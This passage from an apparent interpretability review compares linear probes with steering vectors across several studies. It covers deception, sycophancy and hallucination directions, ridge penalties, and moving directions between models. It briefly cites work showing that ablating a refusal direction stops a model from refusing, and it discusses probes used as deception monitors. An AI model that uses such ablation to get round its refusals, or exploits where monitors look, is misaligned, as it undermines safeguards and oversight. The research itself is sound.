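A discriminant gains accuracy by tilting away from the mean difference to cancel noise. As the filter-and-pattern argument suggested, this tilt helps a detector but may contribute nothing when added to an activation. Sadeghi and Becker turned the idea into a prediction. If only the part of a push that lies along the mean difference changes the behaviour, then

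relative effect = (relative strength allowed by the budget) × cos(w, Δμ)

Near the detection end of the family, the cosine was between 0.25 and 0.46, and the budget allowed pushes 1.3 to 1.5 times as strong as those along the mean difference. For example, a cosine of 0.3 and a strength of 1.4 would give 0.3 × 1.4 = 42% of the mean difference's effect.

The formula predicted the shape of the steering curve well, with correlations of 0.91 to 1.00 across the 14 directions. For truthfulness in Llama, it predicted an effect of 0.74 at λ = 10τ, matching the measured value, but overestimated the effect at λ = τ (0.38 against 0.21). It also explains how a slight correction for variance can help. In Qwen, the direction at λ = 100τ had a predicted effect of 1.11 and a measured effect of 1.12. Its cosine with the mean difference cannot exceed 1, so the gain came from disturbing neutral text less, which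 allowed stronger steering.

The prediction was too low for Gemma and for intermediate sentiment directions. Gemma's mean difference contains a large component that neither detects nor steers, so a direction with a low cosine to the mean difference does not necessarily have a weak effect. For sentiment in Llama and Qwen, some of the variation perpendicular to the mean difference apparently steers too.

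### Correlated variation that the model does not use

Correcting for variance becomes especially risky in directions where activations hardly vary. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, studied this with linear regression probes, which predict a number instead of a yes-or-no label. They described activations by their principal components, which are uncorrelated directions ordered by variance. The probe's weight on component i is then

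wᵢ = covᵢ / (σᵢ² + λ/n)

Here covᵢ is the component's covariance with the target, σᵢ² is its variance, n is the number of examples and λ is the strength of the ridge penalty, which penalises squared weights. Without the penalty, a component with very little variance can get a very large weight even if its covariance with the target is tiny.

Suppose the target has variance 1 and there are 8,000 examples. A component with a standard deviation of 0.001 that is unrelated to the target will still typically have a covariance with it of about 0.000011 by chance. Dividing that by the component's variance, 0.000001, gives a weight of about 11. A component that is related to the target, with a standard deviation of 2 and a covariance of 1, gets a weight of only 0.25. Setting λ/n to 1.25 reduces the first weight almost to zero and the second to 0.19.

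For yes-or-no labels, a ridge probe points along w(λ) with λ/n in place of λ, because the covariances between the activations and the label are a multiple of the mean difference, and the variation between the classes changes only the length of the solution. Sadeghi and Becker's results fit the theory at small λ, where steering towards truthfulness had almost no effect up to about λ = 0.1τ.

Emneby and colleagues tested the theory in Llama-2-7B, using the birth years of famous people. They replaced one person's activation along the probe's direction with another's and checked whether the model's predicted decade of birth changed to match. For comparison, they used gradient descent to train a direction that would make these swaps work.

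| Direction | Error predicting the year | Error after a swap | Variance along it | Angle to the trained direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe without a penalty | 0.067 | 13.7 | 0.021 | 84.7° |
| Ridge probe with the best penalty | 0.251 | 7.07 | 3.83 | 26.3° |
| Trained on swaps | 0.689 | 6.42 | 8.28 | 0° |

The probe without a penalty fits the birth years best, but swapping along it leaves the error the same as with no intervention. A moderate penalty almost halves the error, and a stronger one raises it again. The researchers chose the penalty by its effect in the swaps, so they did not select the ridge probe purely as a detector.

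In Llama-2, the unpenalised probe's prediction error rose from 0.05 to 0.38 on held-out data, which revealed the problem. Held-out data did not reveal it in the other test, which used a four-layer toy transformer trained on sequences from a simple random process. There, the unpenalised probe predicted the target about ten times more accurately than the ridge probe on new sequences, but still had almost no influence on the output. A probe can therefore generalise well by reading variation that the model never uses.

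In these tests, though, a swap moves an activation only as far as two people naturally differ along the direction, so swaps along the unpenalised direction were about 13 times smaller than those along the ridge direction. The tests show that natural variation along the unpenalised direction doesn't affect the output. Steering, which can use any strength, might still have an effect.

The best penalty also differs from Sadeghi and Becker's steering optimum. In Llama-2, it corresponds to at most about 0.2τ, because a single component with a variance of 25,570 greatly raises the average variance. The studies use different targets and interventions, but the contrast suggests that researchers should not copy a value such as 100τ from one setting to another.

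### Deception, high stakes and sycophancy

Truthfulness of prepared answers and the sentiment of a word are simpler than most behaviours a developer would want to control. Bajwa and Poesio tested deception, high stakes and sycophancy in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They steered the model with three kinds of direction: a mean difference and a logistic probe, which both average over tokens, and an attention probe, which learns how much weight to give each token.

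The table shows each direction's AUROC on unfamiliar data and how far the strongest push towards the behaviour moved the model's yes-or-no judgement of a transcript. A shift of 1 equals the normal gap between transcripts with and without the behaviour. Each cell lists the values for the mean difference, the logistic probe and the attention probe, in that order.

| Test | AUROC | Shift in judgement |
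|---|---|---|
| Deception in role-play | 0.654 / 0.706 / 0.657 | 0.35 / 0.04 / 0.21 |
| High stakes in real conversations | 0.737 / 0.774 / 0.755 | 1.34 / 0.32 / 0.68 |
| Sycophancy on arithmetic | 0.802 / 0.825 / 0.861 | uneven / near 0 / 0.77 |

For deception and high stakes, the logistic probe detects best, but the mean difference changes the judgement most. A fourth direction, the mean difference at the last token, detects sycophancy best (AUROC 0.879), but only the attention probe has an effect on sycophancy that rises steadily with strength. Bajwa and Poesio conclude that sycophancy reverses the pattern found for the other two behaviours.

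They suspect that the data cause much of the reversal, because averaging over tokens dilutes the signal in these templated replies. The attention probe can learn to concentrate on the answer, and in one example it gave the repeated answer token 38% of its weight.

The detection results support this account. When both methods average over tokens, logistic regression still detects sycophancy better than the mean difference. The mean difference does better only when both use the last token, scoring 0.879 against 0.847 for logistic regression. So which method detects better depends more on which tokens they use than on the behaviour.

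The part of the explanation about steering is untested, because Bajwa and Poesio never steered with the last-token mean difference. The attention probe's direction came mainly from the tokens where the replies differ, so a mean difference taken at those tokens might have steered well too. In other respects the comparison favoured mean differences, since they were used to choose the layers, and the calibration rule moved activations a shorter distance along the logistic probes' directions.

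The reversal also depends on how steering is measured. The attention probe changed the model's judgement of sycophancy but hardly changed its generated replies. Only the mean difference produced highly sycophantic replies, and it did so at a strength that damaged the text. No direction is therefore clearly best for steering sycophancy when steering is judged by generated replies.

For deception in role-play, the strongest push along the mean difference shifted the judgement by 0.35, but the average deception rating of the model's own replies stayed at 6.71 out of 10. The coherence of the replies fell from 6.25 to 4.12. The two measures agreed better on short high-stakes prompts resembling the training data, where the same push raised the rating of the replies from 4.08 to 7.54. The other two directions raised it to only about 5.3. Each average covers 24 replies, and the researchers did not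 check the judge's ratings against human ones.

The best layers for detection and steering can also differ, so a layer chosen for a monitor can be a poor place to intervene. For high stakes and sycophancy, detection worked best at layers 20 and 19 respectively, but the most effective block for steering was layers 6 to 10. For deception, the best detection layer was 12, which fell inside the most effective steering block, layers 11 to 15.

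### Perfect detection of invented entities

Mean differences can fail as steering directions too. In Gemma-2-2B, Galeone and colleagues' mean difference detected questions about invented entities almost perfectly, but adding it to the activations made the model refuse less often and invent more answers.

The mean difference probably steered less well than the other detector because its label marks whether the question contains an invented name, not whether the model declines to answer. It can therefore represent unfamiliarity without representing refusal. The other detector, built from the output vectors of opening words, lowered the rate of invented answers from about 70% to 40% on 100 questions, without causing refusals on 50 questions about real entities.

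Galeone and colleagues then rotated this direction by 15 degrees towards a refusal direction. On a harder set of questions, the refusal rate rose from 40% to 73% for obviously invented names and from 13% to 60% for subtler inventions, and the model wrongly refused one of 55 real questions. But they compared the rotated direction only with no steering. A smaller test compared the rotated and unrotated directions, and the refusal rates were 90% and 85%, a difference of one question in 20. The evidence therefore supports steering with output words more strongly than the rotation.

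Output format was easier to control. Gemma normally wraps JSON, a data format, in markers that display it as code. One direction, the output vector for an opening brace minus the one for the marker, both detected this habit and removed it on every query. A second direction, computed from activations with and without the marker, was nearly perpendicular to the first and did not both detect and remove the habit.

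Sadeghi and Becker tested hallucination using labels from each model's own answers. They gave each model 4,000 trivia questions, allowed it to say "I don't know", and compared the questions it answered correctly at least once in six attempts with those it never answered correctly. The model had declined to answer most of the second group, so the mean difference was closely tied to abstaining.

Steering along this direction made the models abstain much more often on errors they did not repeat consistently. The table gives the increase in percentage points.

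| Questions | Llama | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong, with varying answers | 44 | 30 | 18 |
| Wrong, with a consistent answer | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| Correct | 7 | 3 | 1 |
| Wrong, with varying answers (random direction) | 7 | 9 | 1 |

The method mostly turns uncertain errors into abstentions and leaves confident errors in place. It rarely makes the model answer correctly. The detection direction did almost as well as the mean difference in Qwen and Gemma and somewhat worse in Llama, where it raised abstention on uncertain errors by 32 points, compared with 44 for the mean difference. The gap may be smaller for this concept partly because the best detector sometimes lay as far along the family as 32τ, well towards the mean difference.

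The two directions can also work together. Using a detector to select which questions to steer reduced the harm to Llama's correct answers from 7 points to 2, while keeping 65% of the gain on uncertain errors. But selecting questions by a simple measure of uncertainty in the first answer token worked better in Llama, keeping 90% of the gain with about 3 points of harm.

### Sufficient and necessary directions

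A direction is sufficient for a behaviour if adding it to the activation makes the behaviour appear, and necessary if removing it stops the behaviour. Removing a unit-length direction w means replacing the activation h with h − (w·h)w, which sets the score w·h to zero and leaves everything perpendicular to w unchanged.

A direction can be sufficient to cause a behaviour without being necessary for it. Suppose a model flatters the user whenever either of two signals is strong. A developer who has found only one of them could induce flattery by adding it, but removing it would not prevent flattery on prompts where the other is strong.

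Most of the steering results above test whether a direction is sufficient to produce a behaviour. Bajwa and Poesio steered only transcripts without the behaviour, even when they pushed away from it, and left suppression as a separate test for future work. Pushing away from a direction also differs from removing it, because a strong negative push can move an activation far past zero and change the output in a new way.

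In Galeone and colleagues' study, removing the detection component at the last layer barely changed the model's next-token prediction after a question about the invented country Norlandia. The model still began its reply with "Nor". This suggests that the component is not necessary for that prediction, but the reply could go on to invent a capital or to say that the country is fictional. Testing whether the component is necessary for hallucination would require scoring the whole reply.

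They cite refusal of harmful requests as a behaviour that passes the stronger test. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found that removing the mean difference between harmful and harmless prompts stopped the model from refusing. This result does not necessarily extend to behaviours with several causes. In Galeone and colleagues' test, for example, Llama-3.2-1B refused every question about invented entities, although its detection and refusal directions were almost as far from parallel as Gemma's. Its refusals must have depended on a signal that the detection direction did not capture.

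### Predicting which behaviours can be steered

Even a direction that works on average may have no effect on many prompts and shift behaviour the wrong way on others. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, looked for signs of this unreliability in the training data. He used mean differences to steer Llama-2-7B-Chat on 36 sets of two-choice questions about an assistant's behaviour and personality.

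Each training pair gives a difference between an activation with the behaviour and one without it. One predictor of reliable steering was how similar these differences were in direction. Averaging them can hide disagreement. If half the pairs differ by (1, 1) and half by (1, −1), the mean is (1, 0), which describes neither group. If the behaviour depends on the second coordinate, with opposite signs in the two groups, those coordinates cancel and the mean difference leaves the behaviour out entirely.

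The other predictor was how well the steering direction separates the two groups of activations. Braun interprets poor separation as a sign that a single straight direction does not capture the behaviour well. This finding is compatible with Sadeghi and Becker's because Braun studies which behaviours respond to a mean difference, while they study which direction works best for a given behaviour.

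Galeone and colleagues found that the angle between a detection direction and a steering direction did not predict whether steering worked, because many nearly perpendicular directions can detect the same thing. Their two cases differed in how well the steering direction itself detected the behaviour. The steering direction for output format did so almost perfectly, but the refusal direction separated real from invented entities with an AUROC of only about 0.7.

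Gemma-3-12B is an exception to this rule, because its mean difference steered truthfulness well but detected it barely better than chance. Separation may therefore be a better guide when comparing behaviours within one model than when comparing models. Separation also depends on the training examples, as does the vector itself. When Braun compared seven types of training prompt, the steering vectors for the same behaviour pointed in different directions but performed about equally well.

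### Carrying directions to another model

Moving a direction between models also requires treating probes and steering vectors differently. Sadeghi and Becker first learned a linear map from model A's activations to model B's on neutral texts, and another in the opposite direction:

h_B ≈ M h_A + b and h_A ≈ N h_B + b′

A push δ in model A becomes Mδ in model B, because the constant b cancels. A probe w must instead preserve its score, w·h_A. Substituting the second map into this score gives (Nᵀw)·h_B plus a constant, so the probe in model B is Nᵀw. Pushes and probes differ in the same way when one changes the coordinates of a single model.

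When the researchers used the steering rule to transfer Gemma's mean differences to the other models, the transferred directions had 62% to 81% of the effect of those models' own mean differences. With the probe rule, they had between −13% and 7% of that effect.

Across 12 combinations of source, target and concept, transferred probes kept 81% to 91% of the target probe's above-chance AUROC. Transferred mean differences kept 44% to 93% of the target's own steering effect, and this share was lower than the probe's in 11 of the 12 combinations. The gap was larger for the abstention direction, where probes kept 89% to 96% and steering vectors kept 30% to 79%.

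The choice of measures may partly explain this. A probe with an AUROC near 1 can lose much of its separation between the groups while its AUROC falls only slightly. When separation was measured as the distance between the groups in standard deviations, the truthfulness and sentiment probes kept 65% to 79% of it, and their advantage held in nine combinations instead of 11. The maps also fitted text about the concepts less well than neutral text, so some of the steering loss may come from the maps. All 12 combinations involve the same three models, so their results are not independent. Nine of the 12 were inconclusive by the criteria Sadeghi and Becker had fixed in advance.

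A transferred vector can steer the target model even when it doesn't resemble the target's own direction. The two sentiment vectors transferred to Gemma had cosines of −0.17 and −0.02 with Gemma's mean difference, yet they had about 70% of its steering effect. Most of Gemma's mean difference lies along directions unrelated to sentiment, and the transferred vectors probably steered through the smaller part that carries sentiment.
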